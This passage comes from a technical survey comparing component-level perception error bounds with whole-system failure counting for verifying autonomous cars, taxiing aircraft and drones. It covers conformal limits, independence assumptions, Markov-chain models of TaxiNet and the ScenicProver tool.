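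According to Lindemann and colleagues, if the errors have a continuous distribution, the coverage of a randomly drawn batch follows a beta distribution centred near 1 − α, which narrows as the batch grows. The experiments by Geng and colleagues fit this. In one, a small simulated car has to climb a hill with the help of a camera network. The researchers used up to about 1,950 episodes to set limits for 95% coverage, then tested the limits on 2,000 new episodes. Across 16 variants of the method, measured coverage ranged from 94.2% to 96.1%, and seven variants fell below 95%. With 1,500 calibration episodes and 2,000 test episodes, chance alone typically shifts measured coverage by about 0.7 points, so these shortfalls do not contradict the theorem. But a regulator who required 95% coverage with high confidence would need a wider limit than the method produced.

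### Counting failures on the same episodes

The two approaches need the same 2,995 episodes when nothing goes wrong, and whole-system sampling does as well or better when something does.

Suppose the engineer has proved that the car does not hit the obstacle if no reading is more than 2 m too high. Call an episode a *violation* if some reading is more than 2 m too high, and a *failure* if the car hits the obstacle. The proof implies that every failure is also a violation, so any set of N episodes has at most as many failures as violations. The Clopper-Pearson bound increases with the count, so at the same confidence the bound from the failures is never higher than the bound from the violations.

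Suppose the car makes 299 approaches without a collision, but two of them contain violations. In one, the camera shows 39 m at a true distance of 35 m. In the other, it shows 12.7 m at 10.2 m, but the car still brakes in time because the reading is below 13 m. At 95% confidence, the engineer who counts violations can claim that the car collides in at most 2.09% of approaches, while the tester who counts collisions can claim at most 1%.

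Choosing the limit from the data does not help the engineer. If the engineer sets it at the second-largest error, as in the example with 99 approaches, and it is at most 2 m, then at most one approach exceeded 2 m. At most one therefore ended in a collision, so counting collisions supports at least as strong a claim. If none of the 99 approaches ended in a collision, the tester can claim a failure probability of at most 3.0% with 95% confidence. The engineer's original claim was 5%, and it held only on average.

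This comparison is fair as long as failures are no harder to observe than errors, which is usually true of the data the theorem requires. On-policy data comes from the complete car driving itself, so each calibration episode already ends in a collision or a safe stop, and the tester only needs to record which.

In the braking example, the tester can count the program's failures even when a human drives. Until the brakes come on, the car moves at 10 m/s whatever the camera shows, and after that the readings no longer matter. If the driver holds that speed to the 10 m mark and then swerves, the tester can tell from the recorded readings when the program would have braked, and from the known braking distance whether the car would have stopped in time. Both this check and the engineer's proof rely on the 10 m braking distance.

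Collecting more data does not remove the gap between the engineer's bound and the tester's. With more episodes, the engineer's bound converges to the true probability of a violation, while the tester's converges to the true probability of a collision. If 5% of approaches contain a violation and 1% end in a collision, the engineer can never prove a collision bound below 5%.

The engineer could close the gap by replacing the largest error with a better score, such as the lowest distance the camera shows before the 10 m mark. The car collides exactly when this reading is above 13 m, so counting violations of a 13 m limit on the score is the same as counting collisions, which is the whole-system approach.

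For a fixed system and a fixed set of complete episodes, then, the component approach cannot reduce the amount of data. Any saving has to come from data that is cheaper than complete episodes or from assumptions that a plain count does not make. (Reusing evidence after a change to the car is a separate advantage, and so is proving some scenes safe so that nobody has to sample them.)

### Frames instead of episodes

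Taking a photograph requires fewer resources than driving toward an obstacle. For the braking car, the proof also shows that the photographs that matter are those taken between 10 and 11 m from the obstacle. The car takes only one reading in that stretch, and it is the last chance to brake, so the probability of a collision is at most the probability that this reading is above 13 m.

An engineer can measure that chance without driving. They park the car at a random distance between 10 and 11 m from an obstacle, in randomly chosen light and weather, and take one picture. If 2,995 such pictures produce no reading above 13 m, the collision probability is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. This takes as many data points as before, but each one is only a picture from a parked car.

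The parked camera's pictures must match what the moving camera would capture, including blur and vibration. The pictures must also be independent. A car that takes ten readings a second collects 2,995 frames in 97 approaches of 31 readings each, but if the light stays the same throughout each approach, those frames contain only 97 independent samples of the light. If all 97 approaches are free of errors, they support a bound of 3.0% on the error rate. Taking 2,995 pictures in five minutes from a parked car would be worse, since they would all show one obstacle in one light.

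Lindemann and colleagues describe a more general way of using frames, which covers every position and not just the typical ones. The engineer lays a grid over the possible states, collects a separate calibration set at each grid point, and computes a conformal limit for each. To extend the result to the states between grid points, the engineer needs to know how fast the camera image can change as the car moves and how fast the network's output can change with the image. If the maximum rates are L₁ and L₂, and no state is further than ε from a grid point, the limit that holds everywhere is

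largest grid limit + (L₁L₂ + 1) × ε

Ten evenly spaced grid points between 10 and 11 m put every distance in that range within 5 cm of a grid point. If the distance reading can change by at most 4 m for each metre the car moves, its error can change by at most 5 m per metre, because the true distance also changes. The correction is therefore 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 m, and the error limits at the grid points must be 1.75 m or less to stay within the 2 m tolerance. Average coverage of 99.9% at each grid point takes at least 999 pictures per point, or 9,990 in all.

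The 4 m is the weak part of this calculation. An engineer can measure how the reading changes in the pictures at hand, but the formula needs the largest possible change, and Lindemann and colleagues note that a mathematical description of a camera is usually unavailable.

The guarantee also covers only one reading at a time, at a state fixed in advance. That is enough for the braking car, which needs only one good reading, but a lane-keeping car needs every reading to be good for minutes on end. At ten readings a second, a minute contains 600 readings, so an allowance of 0.1% for the whole minute leaves each reading about one in 600,000. Each grid point would then need at least 599,999 pictures. The car's later positions also depend on its earlier errors, so the engineer can no longer treat those positions as fixed in advance. Lindemann and colleagues consider it an open problem to design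 controllers with guarantees for the whole system, from camera to motion.

### Starting positions

A whole-system count applies to the mix of starting positions the tester drew from. Reachable sets cover every starting position in X₀ at once, so the proof still holds if the mix changes.

The error limit may not hold for every starting state. Waite and colleagues allow the error at each step to depend on earlier errors and on the starting state, and the theorem's α is an average over random starts. Suppose the braking car's camera is unreliable when the obstacle is between 10.1 and 10.2 m away, because a lamp post then lines up with the obstacle. Only cars that start at certain distances take a reading in that range. Their collision probability could be ten times the average, and the theorem would still be true.

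The engineer can avoid this by assuming that the errors have the same distribution whatever the starting position. Suppose a regulator wants a failure probability below 0.1%, at 95% confidence, separately for each of ten bands of starting positions. The tester needs 2,995 clean episodes in each band, or 29,950 in total. The engineer needs 2,995 in total, because the proof covers all ten bands and the same error limit applies to each. But to check the assumption this precisely, the engineer would need all 29,950 episodes.

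### Treating readings as independent

The largest savings come from assuming that the camera's errors are independent from one reading to the next. Suppose the braking car takes its last three useful readings at 12.5, 11.5 and 10.5 m, and at each of them the camera has a 5% chance of showing more than 13 m. Leaving aside cars that an earlier reading has already stopped, a collision again takes three high readings in a row. If the readings are independent, its probability is

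0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0125%

If the three readings are always high together, it is 5%, which is 400 times as much.

Both figures rest on the same data. To show that a reading is high at most 5% of the time at each of the three distances, an engineer needs 80 clean pictures per distance, or 240 in all, for 95% confidence in the three statements together. With the independence assumption, these pictures support the claim that at most 0.0125% of episodes end in a collision. A tester who counts whole episodes needs 23,965 of them without a collision to support the same claim.

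Real cameras probably lie somewhere in between. Suppose 2% of approaches have strong glare, and each reading on those approaches has an 80% chance of being high. On the other approaches, the chance is about 3.5%, which keeps the overall rate for a single reading at 5%.

| Relation between readings | Second reading high, given that the first was | Third reading high, given that the first two were | Collision |
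|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5% | 5% | 0.0125% |
| Glare on 2% of approaches | 28% | 74% | 1.03% |
| Always high together | 100% | 100% | 5% |

Testing one frame at a time gives the same 5% in all three cases. With the glare, the car collides 82 times as often as the independence calculation predicts. A tester who ran 2,000 episodes and saw 21 collisions could claim a failure probability of about 1.5% or less, well below the 5% bound that the frame data supports without any assumption about dependence.

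Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, show how the form of a model can introduce such an assumption. They divide the states of an automatic braking system into cells. For each cell, they estimate an interval for the probability of detecting the obstacle, wide enough to allow for limited data and variation within the cell. A program then combines these intervals with a model of the car, multiplying probabilities step by step, to compute a lower bound on the probability that the car stays safe. They prove that, with high probability, the model is conservative, so the real car is at least as safe as the computed bound.

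The proof applies to a system in which the chance of detection depends on the current state. If the state includes distance but not glare, the model assigns the same interval to a reading whether or not the previous one was wrong. An interval of 3% to 7% would cover the glare example's average of 5%, but not the 28% after a high first reading or the 74% after two. Adding glare to the state would solve the problem for glare, but an engineer can add only the causes they have thought of.

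*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) measures the effect of one such cause on an aircraft that taxis by camera. For a nominal starting position, separate perception models for bright and dark conditions give a failure probability of 3% when both parts of the run are bright and 55% when both are dark. A single model built from the pooled data gives 31%. This is close to the average of the bright and dark runs, so pooling distorts the overall failure probability little here, but it hides that the aircraft fails more than half the time in the dark. In the braking example, pooling the approaches with and without glare also distorts the overall failure probability, lowering it from 1.03% to 0.0125%.

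In other tests, the timing of errors mattered more than their frequency. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes simulations in which a car with imperfect detection follows another vehicle. The share of runs without a collision rose until the car detected the vehicle in about 75% of frames, then stayed flat. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect. A car that can follow safely while missing every fourth frame may be unsafe if it misses the same number of frames in a row.

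*The missing link* (2021), which develops a written safety argument for perception components, makes this step explicit. A dangerous event usually takes a sequence of errors, but component tests measure errors frame by frame. The argument therefore includes a "linking expression", a formula that bounds the probability of the sequence using the probabilities for single frames. In its example, a car misplaces an oncoming vehicle in several frames, miscalculates the vehicle's speed, and makes a dangerous left turn. The formula may differ between conditions such as dry weather and rain, because rain can cause errors in successive frames. For the braking car, the multiplication above is one linking expression. Another is the smallest of the three probabilities, 5%, which is a valid bound under any kind of dependence.

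The multiplication is still useful for proving that a car is unsafe. According to *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, overestimates at neighbouring times are likely to be positively correlated. If a high reading makes the following ones more likely to be high, the true collision probability is at least the product of the separate probabilities. The braking car would then collide in at least 0.0125% of approaches, which is enough to reject it if the target is 0.01%. The paper uses a lower bound of this kind to show that a vehicle misses its safety target, but such a bound cannot show that a car meets its target.

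Independence is easier to defend between different sensors than between successive frames from one camera. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) estimates that showing a car is safe enough without further assumptions takes more than a billion hours of driving, which it equates to recording 3.3 million cars for a year. The paper reduces this figure by assuming that its sensor systems make approximately independent mistakes, and argues that some pairs of sensors have completely uncorrelated errors. If two sensors each miss a danger in one hour out of 31,600, and the misses are independent, both miss it in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Supporting the one-in-31,600 rate would take about 95,000 hours without a miss for each sensor, roughly a ten-thousandth of the billion hours.

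An engineer can test whether the readings are independent, but the test is weak at detecting rare shared causes, which matter most. In 1,000 approaches by the braking car, the first reading would be high in about 50. If the readings were independent, the second would also be high in two or three of these. With the glare, it would be high in about 14, and the engineer would notice the difference. A different cause that made all three readings high on one approach in 1,000 would add 0.1% to the collision probability, eight times the figure calculated from independence. In 1,000 approaches, it would appear once on average and quite possibly not at all. Ruling it out at 95% confidence takes 2,995 complete approaches. Supporting the full 0.0125% claim without assuming independence takes 23,965, the same number the tester needed.

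## Simulation studies that bound perception error and verify the rest

Simulation studies of the component approach differ on whether they assume that perception errors are independent from one step to the next. Geng and colleagues don't need this assumption because their reachable sets allow for any pattern of errors within the limits. Two studies of an aircraft that follows a taxiway by camera do assume independence when they turn recorded errors into probabilities and multiply them across steps. Their method estimates the failure probability itself, while the reachable sets give only an upper bound on it.

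### A car that has to climb a hill

The main test in Geng and colleagues' study is Mountain Car, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning (training a controller by trial and reward). A car starts at rest in a valley and must reach the top of the hill on its right. Its engine is too weak to climb directly, so it has to roll up the left-hand slope first to gather speed. Position runs from −1.2 to 0.6, and the physics fits in two lines:

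new position = position + velocity
new velocity = velocity + 0.0015 × thrust − 0.0025 × cos(3 × position)

One neural network estimates the car's position from a 400 × 600 pixel grey image, and a second, much smaller one chooses the thrust. Earlier work had proved that the second network gets the car to the top when it receives the true position and velocity, so the open question is how much error in the position estimate the car can tolerate and still reach the top.

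The researchers blurred the images during the runs, which made the camera much less accurate at some positions than at others. They call this a test under distribution shift because the network had not been trained on blurred images. But the calibration runs had the same blur as the test runs, so the guarantee covers that blur and not, for example, fog.

The study used 4,000 simulated runs of 90 steps, with starting positions drawn uniformly between −0.55 and −0.45. It kept 2,000 runs for testing, used 500 to divide the track into regions, and used the other 1,500 to set an error limit for each region. The target was for at least 95% of new runs to stay within all the limits. The 500 runs have to be separate from the 1,500. Otherwise the regions would fit the runs used to set the limits better than they fit new runs, and the errors on the two sets would no longer be exchangeable.

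### Why regions help

The study's baseline is an existing method that sets a separate error limit for each time step, which works well if errors grow or shrink with time. With blurred images, the error depends on the car's position. Cars that start in different places reach the same high-error stretch of track at different steps, so a time-based limit has to be wide at every step when any car might be there. A position-based limit is wide only on that stretch.

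The program that searches for regions starts with 1,000 random ways of cutting the track and scores each one. It keeps the better half, combines pairs of them, makes some random changes, and repeats this 100 times. The scoring gives a data point at step 22 a tenth of the weight of one at the start, because the verifier computes each reachable set from the previous one and excess width at the beginning carries through the rest of the run. A poor search would produce loose limits but not false ones, because the search doesn't use the 1,500 calibration runs.

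Using more regions means setting each region's limit at a higher quantile of its errors. With one region, the limit for 95% coverage is the 75th largest of 1,500 errors. With seven regions that share the 5% equally, each region gets 0.71%, and its limit is the tenth largest error if every run passes through every region. Seven regions therefore help only if errors differ a lot between them. Waite and colleagues gave all regions equal shares in their earlier version of the method. Geng and colleagues also had the search program divide the 5% unevenly, which usually helped a little.

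The table shows some of their results. The total width is the sum of the reachable sets' widths over all steps, so a smaller number means a tighter result.

| Method | Total width | Widest step | Hours to verify | Test runs within limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven regions, equal shares | 4.360 | 0.115 | 256.0 | 95.2% |
| Seven regions, uneven shares | 4.362 | 0.114 | 282.7 | 94.8% |
| Four regions, uneven shares | 5.254 | 0.166 | 110.6 | 95.2% |
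| Two regions, uneven shares | 9.496 | 0.434 | 96.4 | 95.2% |
| Time-based, best of four | 5.508 | 0.177 | 48.4 | 94.2% |
| Time-based, worst of four | 6.611 | 0.225 | 49.1 | 95.3% |

The best regional result is 21% tighter than the best time-based one, but took more than five times as long to verify. With two or three regions, the regional method did worse than the best baseline. The differences in coverage are small enough to be due to chance.

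The hours are for a program that split the starting range, −0.55 to −0.45, into 200 pieces and worked on them in parallel. Geng and colleagues give the size of each piece as 10⁻⁴, but 200 pieces of that size would cover only a fifth of the range, so one of the two figures is probably a misprint.

### Merging branches, and a racing car

Verification takes longer with more regions because a reachable set can straddle a boundary between regions with different error limits. The program then has to follow each part of the set separately, and each part may split again at the next boundary.

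Geng and colleagues limit this growth by merging branches when their number exceeds a cap. The program groups branches whose centres are close together and encloses each group in one larger set. The larger set contains some states that no branch could reach, so merging makes the result more conservative, but it saves time and can allow a verification to finish that otherwise never would. In the Mountain Car experiment the cap was 300 and the number of branches never reached it, so the tighter sets there come entirely from the regions.

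Merging mattered in their other experiment, in which a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car has to take a corner. A laser scanner measures the distance to the walls in 21 directions, and a network estimates how far the car is from a reference path. A filter then refines the estimate by tracking 2,000 guesses about the car's position. The controller always steers 15 degrees left or right, depending on the sign of the estimate. Whenever the estimate could be either positive or negative, the reachable set splits in two, which caused most of the branching.

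The researchers again simulated 4,000 runs, this time of 50 steps, or five seconds, and used 1,000 to choose regions and 1,000 to set limits. With nine regions and a cap of 25 branches, verification took 49 hours and proved that the car stays at least 9 cm from the walls. A cap of 100 took 109 hours and raised the proven distance to 20.95 cm, while a cap of 500 took 336 hours and gave the same distance. The car is closest to a wall just after the corner, when there are still few branches, so raising the cap from 100 to 500 only tightened the sets later in the run.

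The regions helped less here than on the hill. The smallest total area of the reachable sets was 2.456 m², half a percent below the best time-based result of 2.469 m². The best proven distance was 21.12 cm, against 19.99 cm for the time-based limits. Between 96.6% and 97.7% of test runs stayed within the regional limits, more than the 95% target. Geng and colleagues attribute the excess to the rule that adds up each region's share of the 5% of runs allowed to break a limit, which is exact only if no run breaks two limits. So the regional limits are still wider than they need to be.

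The proof shows that, with probability at least 95%, the simulated racing car stays at least about 21 cm from every wall for five seconds. The equations assume that the tyres never slip, so the proof does not cover a car that skids.

### Counting the same runs

A whole-system tester could have used the same simulations to count failures, such as Mountain Car runs in which the car does not reach the top within 90 steps. Geng and colleagues do not report this count. Their coverage figures concern violations of the error limits, not failed runs.

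If none of the 1,500 calibration runs failed, the Clopper-Pearson bound on the failure probability is 0.2% at 95% confidence, compared with 5% in the study. The tester also doesn't need to set runs aside for choosing regions or checking coverage, so all 4,000 would count, and if none of them failed the bound would be 0.075%. Even with about 60 failures in the 1,500 runs, the bound would be below 5%.

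The component method cannot reach 0.2% with this data. With seven regions and 1,500 runs, the limits are finite only if the total allowance is at least 7/1,501, or 0.47%. At that allowance, each limit would be the largest error recorded in its region, and the reachable sets would be wider than those in the table.

A tester can also record how close the racing car comes to a wall in each run and rank the results, which gives a distance that 95% of new runs will exceed. If the proof is right, this distance is likely to be at least as large as the proven one.

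The reachable sets have some advantages over the count, since they cover every starting position and can be used to check many requirements at once. An engineer who has the racing car's reachable sets can check it against a new obstacle or a speed limit without using more of the 5% error allowance, provided the obstacle does not change what the scanner sees. The tester would have to divide the allowance among the requirements, although this raises the bounds only a little. With ten requirements and 1,500 clean runs, the bound for each rises from 0.2% to 0.35%.

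### From misreadings to a Markov chain

A reachable set treats an error that occurs once in a thousand runs the same as one that occurs every time, as long as both are within the limit. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) take into account how often each error occurs. They studied TaxiNet, a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. From each camera image, the network estimates the aircraft's sideways distance from the line and its heading. A run fails if the aircraft is more than 8 m from the line or turns more than 35 degrees away from it.

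They divided the taxiway into five strips, each 3.2 m wide, and the heading into left, straight and right. They then took 11,108 labelled images and counted how often the network put the aircraft in the wrong category. The result is a *confusion matrix*. For the heading, it looks like this:

| True heading | Read as left | Read as straight | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,010 | 91 | 0 |
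| Straight | 2,139 | 4,748 | 148 |
| Right | 211 | 744 | 1,017 |

The network classifies a straight aircraft correctly in 67.5% of images and as turned left in 30.4%. In the model, these percentages replace the camera and the network. At each step, the model draws a reading at random from the row for the aircraft's true position and heading, the control program picks a steering command, and the aircraft moves to its next state. The model is a *Markov chain* because the next state depends only on the current one and fixed probabilities. The program PRISM calculates the probability that the chain ever reaches a failure. This calculation took less than 0.1 seconds for 30 steps, because the size of the chain does not depend on the size of the network.

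Păsăreanu and colleagues print the chain's code, so it is possible to follow an aircraft that starts on the centre line and heads straight. On the first move, it correctly continues straight with probability 61.4%. It turns right with probability 26.6%, mostly because the network thinks it is turned left, and it turns left with probability 12.1%. After a wrong right turn, the aircraft is in the strip to the right of the centre and faces right. There it turns right again with probability 3.7%, which takes it past 35 degrees. The probability of both wrong turns is

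0.266 × 0.037 ≈ 1.0%

The other way to fail in two moves, two wrong turns to the left, is far rarer.

The confusion matrix has its own statistical error, so the researchers computed confidence intervals with a second program, but it could only handle a horizon of four steps within two hours. They also left out any misreading that did not occur in the data. The network never read a left heading as a right one in 2,101 images, so the chain treats this as impossible, although at 95% confidence the data only rule out rates above 0.14%.

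### Do misreadings have a memory?

The chain draws a new, independent image at every step, but a real aircraft photographs nearly the same stretch of taxiway in nearly the same light several times in a row.

This can change even the two-move calculation. Suppose that whatever misleads the camera, such as a shadow, is still there on the second move. The first wrong turn happens in 26.6% of conditions and the second in 3.7%. If every condition that causes the second wrong turn also causes the first, both happen in 3.7% of runs, almost four times the chain's figure. If no condition causes both, they never happen together. The confusion matrix is the same in all of these cases, so we can't use it to determine which is true.

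The strips cause a similar problem. An aircraft 1.5 m to the right of the centre line is in the central strip but only 10 cm from its edge, so the network, with an average error of about 1.2 m, will often place it in the next strip. The network is much less likely to misplace an aircraft exactly on the line. The chain uses the same probability for both, although the first aircraft will probably still be near the edge at the next step.

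The assumption is weakest for a safety feature that the researchers added. They used the network's internal values to extract rules that tend to indicate a misreading. If an image triggers one of these rules, the aircraft discards it and takes another, and after ten rejections in a row it aborts. About 82% of images pass, and the heading is correct in 76% of those, compared with 70% of all images. The chain treats rejections as independent, so the probability of ten in a row is 0.179¹⁰, or about three in 100 million. But if a wet patch on the taxiway caused the first rejection, it will probably cause the next nine. If the causes always last that long, the aircraft aborts at 17.9% of steps, which is safe but makes it much less useful.

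Watson, Alur and three colleagues tested lighting, one lasting cause of perception error, in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*. The network estimates the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright TaxiNet images and 53.87% of the dark ones. In the dark, it most often reads a centred, straight aircraft as turned left. As described earlier, the researchers modelled each kind of lighting separately and compared the result with a pooled model, which in effect resamples the lighting at every step. The failure probabilities are for two segments of 20 steps each.

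Each column in the table assumes the aircraft starts where the heading says with a probability of at least 90%, and anywhere otherwise. Each figure is for the worst start that meets this condition.

| Light in the two segments | Centred and straight | One of the three middle strips | An outermost strip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 3.0% | 9.9% | 21.5% |
| Bright, dark | 32.3% | 37.1% | 45.2% |
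| Dark, bright | 36.8% | 57.0% | 45.5% |
| Dark, dark | 55.1% | 69.4% | 61.3% |
| Redrawn at every step | 30.7% | 46.2% | 39.9% |

The accuracy figures imply that about 43% of the images are bright. If the light instead stayed the same throughout each run, with 43% of runs bright, the failure probabilities would be about 33%, 44% and 44%. The pooled chain underestimates these by two and four points in the first and last columns and overestimates the middle one by two or three, so it is not reliably conservative. The errors are small partly because TaxiNet fails so often that a lasting cause of error can add little to the failure probability.

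This test covers only the light. Within each kind of light, the separate chains still draw every image independently, and the paper assumes that the probability of each reading depends only on the light and the aircraft's category. Păsăreanu and colleagues leave a comparison with hardware simulations to future work, so neither study shows how often the complete aircraft fails.

Păsăreanu's *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* describes a method that uses no probabilities. It lets the network's readings be arbitrarily wrong and calculates which ones the aircraft can tolerate. For example, if the aircraft is well to the right of the line and faces right, the network may place it in the centre as long as it reads the heading correctly. A monitor checks the readings during operation and stops the aircraft if they break these rules. This guarantee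 needs no dataset, but the aircraft may stop often. Păsăreanu answers the objection that the chain's dataset may not be representative by saying that the system should be safe at least in the average case. A good result from the chain is then a minimum requirement and does not establish that the aircraft is safe.

### Any order of light and dark

The table above covers four fixed sequences, but nobody knows in advance when a cloud will pass. The scenario paper has a rule for this, which works as follows:

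1. Choose a failure probability ε for one segment.
2. Call a mix of starting states acceptable if an aircraft that starts from it fails with a probability of at most ε in a bright segment, and also in a dark one.
3. Have a solver check that, after either kind of segment, the aircraft that have not failed again form an acceptable mix.

If the check succeeds, each new segment starts from an acceptable mix, whatever came before. The probability of a failure in k segments, in any order, is then at most

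1 − (1 − ε)^k

For TaxiNet, the check succeeds with ε = 30.6%. The bound is 51.8% for two segments and 97.4% for ten. The 51.8% is lower than the table's 55.1% for two dark segments because the table allows some worse starting conditions. If every segment is bright, ε can be 1%, and the bound for ten segments is 9.6%.

The bound can be very loose. The paper also models a small racing car on tracks made of left turns, right turns and straights. On two four-segment tracks with only right turns and straights, the car fails with probabilities of 6.0% and 6.9% from a good start. The rule for any order of right turns and straights uses ε = 13%, which gives a bound of 43% for four segments. If left turns are allowed, ε rises to 74%. The researchers advise treating the high failure probabilities with caution because their models are much simpler than the real systems.

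The rule also requires that the light change only between segments and that the order of the changes not depend on where the aircraft is. Both limits matter outside this example. Clouds don't respond to the aircraft, but a driver who reacts to the car would violate the second condition.

### Can sampling handle an unknown order?

The scenario paper argues that statistical model checking is unsuitable for models with nondeterminism, and so cannot be compared with a guarantee that covers every order. This is true when a tester draws the orders at random, because the resulting bound applies only to that mix of orders. Strategy sampling does not solve the problem, since it can find a bad order but cannot rule out a worse one.

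When there are only a few orders, a tester can test them all. Two segments, each light or dark, have four possible orders. To show at 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 1% for all four, the tester needs 437 failure-free runs per order, or 1,748 in total. This method requires no assumption about memory, but it is impractical for long sequences. Ten segments have 1,024 possible orders and would require about a million runs.

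The tester can also use the paper's rule, which needs a bound on the failure probability of one segment. This bound can come from counting failures. The aircraft can start a segment in 15 combinations of strip and heading, and there are two kinds of light, which makes 30 cases. After 637 runs without a failure in each case, or 19,110 in total, the tester can claim that a segment fails with a probability below 1% in every case. Ten segments in any order then have a failure probability of at most 9.6%.

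This argument still assumes that the category and the light are all that matters about an aircraft at the start of a segment. The Markov chain makes the same assumption at each of the segment's 20 steps, but it needs only labelled images, not runs of the aircraft. For TaxiNet, the choice of method makes little difference to the conclusion. In the dark, even an aircraft that starts centred and straight fails in about 30% of the chain's segments, and a tester would not get 637 runs without a failure at anything like that rate.

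## Experiments that set the two approaches side by side

Few studies give both approaches the same computing time and report both bounds. Vin and colleagues do so for ScenicProver, a tool that lets an engineer prove some parts of a safety argument, test others and assume the rest. It builds on Scenic, a programming language for describing random scenes, such as a highway with a car ahead in randomly chosen weather.

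### Three kinds of evidence

In ScenicProver, a contract's assumption and guarantee are both formulas about a whole run, and they can contain words like "always" and "next". In the paper's braking example, the contract for the program that overrides the throttle is roughly "always, if the next distance reading is at or below the danger threshold, the next command is full braking."

A run satisfies a contract if the guarantee holds or the assumption fails. Every rainy run therefore satisfies a camera contract that assumes dry weather, however badly the camera performs. The engineer needs a second contract for rain.

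For each contract, the tool records a lower bound on the probability that a random run satisfies it, and the confidence level of that bound. The bound can come from three sources.

- **Tests.** The tool simulates a number of runs, counts how many satisfy the contract, and computes a one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound. It fixes the number of runs in advance to avoid the problems of repeated checking.
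- **Proofs.** The engineer supplies a proof in Lean, a language whose checker verifies every step. If the proof passes, the contract gets a probability of 1, whatever the distribution of scenes. The tool can translate only simple loop-free programs into Lean, and the researchers leave the analysis of neural networks to future work.
- **Assumptions.** The engineer states a probability and a confidence, perhaps from a sensor's data sheet, and the tool accepts them as given.

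### Adding failures and multiplying confidences

Suppose tests show that a car's camera keeps its contract in at least 99% of runs and its brakes keep theirs in at least 99.5%, each with 99.9% confidence. ScenicProver combines the two like this:

probability that both contracts hold ≥ 0.99 + 0.995 − 1 = 98.5%
confidence = 0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 99.8%

The first line adds the failure probabilities, 1% and 0.5%. This sum covers the worst case, in which the camera and the brakes never fail in the same run, so it holds however their failures are related.

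The second line multiplies the two confidences, which is valid if the two pieces of evidence are independent. They may not be, because the tool can use the same simulated runs to test several contracts. An engineer who doubts that they are independent can instead add the two 0.1% chances of a wrong bound, which leaves 99.8% confidence without that assumption. This is one part in a million lower than the product.

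Bounding a system's failure probability by adding up bounds for its parts takes many test runs when many parts need testing. To claim with 99% confidence that a system of ten tested parts fails in less than 1% of runs, an engineer could show with 99.9% confidence that each part fails in at most 0.1% of runs. That takes 6,905 runs without a failure, even if each run tests all ten parts. Testing the whole system directly takes 459 runs without a failure.

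A proved part adds nothing to the failure probability, so the method works best when only one or two parts need tests. The engineer must also prove that the parts' contracts together imply the requirement on the whole car. ScenicProver automates the simpler steps of this proof. The last step for the braking car involves nonlinear arithmetic with rounding, which no algorithm can decide in every case, so the researchers proved it by hand.

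### Skipping scenes that a proof covers

Vin and colleagues also introduce a rule called *weak merge*, which joins two contracts that cover different conditions. If the first contract applies in a share s of runs and holds there with probability p₁, and the second holds in the remaining runs with probability p₂, the combined contract holds with probability at least

s × p₁ + (1 − s) × p₂

ScenicProver implements the case in which the engineer has proved the first contract:

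1. Draw a random scene.
2. If it meets the assumption of the proof, count it as a success without simulating it.
3. Otherwise, simulate the run and record whether it satisfies the second contract.
4. Compute the Clopper-Pearson bound from all the scenes drawn.

This works only if the starting scene is enough to tell whether the proof applies. It is enough when the proof depends on weather that stays fixed during a run, but not when it depends on whether another driver cuts in halfway through.

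Suppose an engineer has proved that the braking car is safe in clear weather, which occurs in 60% of scenes. To claim a failure probability below 1% with 95% confidence, the tester still needs 299 scenes without a failure but has to simulate only about 120 of them. In general, if a proof covers a share s of the scenes, m simulations without a failure count as m/(1 − s) scenes, and the bound on the failure probability is multiplied by about 1 − s. A proof that covers half the scenes therefore halves the bound, and one that covers 90% divides it by ten.

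### A drone near a wall

The tool's second example is a simulated inspection drone that must stay more than 1 m from a wall and the floor, but move closer when it is far away. It estimates its position from satellite signals and from a system that combines camera images with motion-sensor readings. The control program lowers the permitted approach speed as the estimated clearance shrinks, reaching zero at 3.2 m.

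The researchers gave each method eight hours. In the plain test, the simulator completed 1,752 flights without a failure, so we can say with 99.9% confidence that the drone meets the requirement with a probability of at least 99.61%.

For the combined method, they proved that the drone is safe when satellite reception is good and the wind is within the rated limits. The proof covered 53% of the scenes. In the same eight hours, the simulator completed 1,738 flights in the other scenes, again without a failure. Counting the scenes covered by the proof, which the simulator skipped, raised the total to 3,718 and the bound to 99.81%.

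The bound on the failure probability fell from 0.39% to 0.19%, a factor of 0.47, almost exactly the share of scenes that the proof did not cover. Plain simulation would have taken about 17 hours to achieve the same improvement, so the proof saved nine hours of computer time. According to Vin and colleagues, Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, wrote the proofs for this example in a few minutes. Lean checks the proofs, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote them.

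The proof starts from three assumptions, which the tool treats as certain. Under the rated conditions, each of the two position estimates is within 0.3 m of the truth, and the drone responds to commands as specified. If these assumptions fail in one proved scene in 200, and the drone then comes too close to the wall, the failure probability could be as high as

0.19% + 0.53 × 0.5% = 0.45%

This is worse than the plain test's 0.39%. The combined method loses its advantage once the assumptions fail in about 0.39% of the proved scenes. Ruling out a failure rate that high with 99.9% confidence would take about 1,750 failure-free tests of the sensors and the drone's response, as many as the flights in the plain test. The combined method still saves testing if the manufacturer has already run those tests, because one set of sensor data can be used for every drone that carries the sensor.

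The example also favours a result with no failures. The satellite error under poor reception is at most 1.5 m, so when the drone stops at an estimated 3.2 m, that error alone would still leave at least 1.7 m of clearance. This may be why no simulated flight failed. If the drone had sometimes failed in scenes outside the proof, those failures would still have counted, whatever had been proved about the other scenes.

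### The braking car's weaker baseline

The braking car must stay more than 5 m behind the car ahead. It measures the distance with a radar, a laser and a camera and uses the middle of the three readings. The radar's specification applies if the car ahead is wide enough, the laser's applies in clear air, and the camera has none. When both specifications apply, two of the three readings are accurate, so the middle one must be too.

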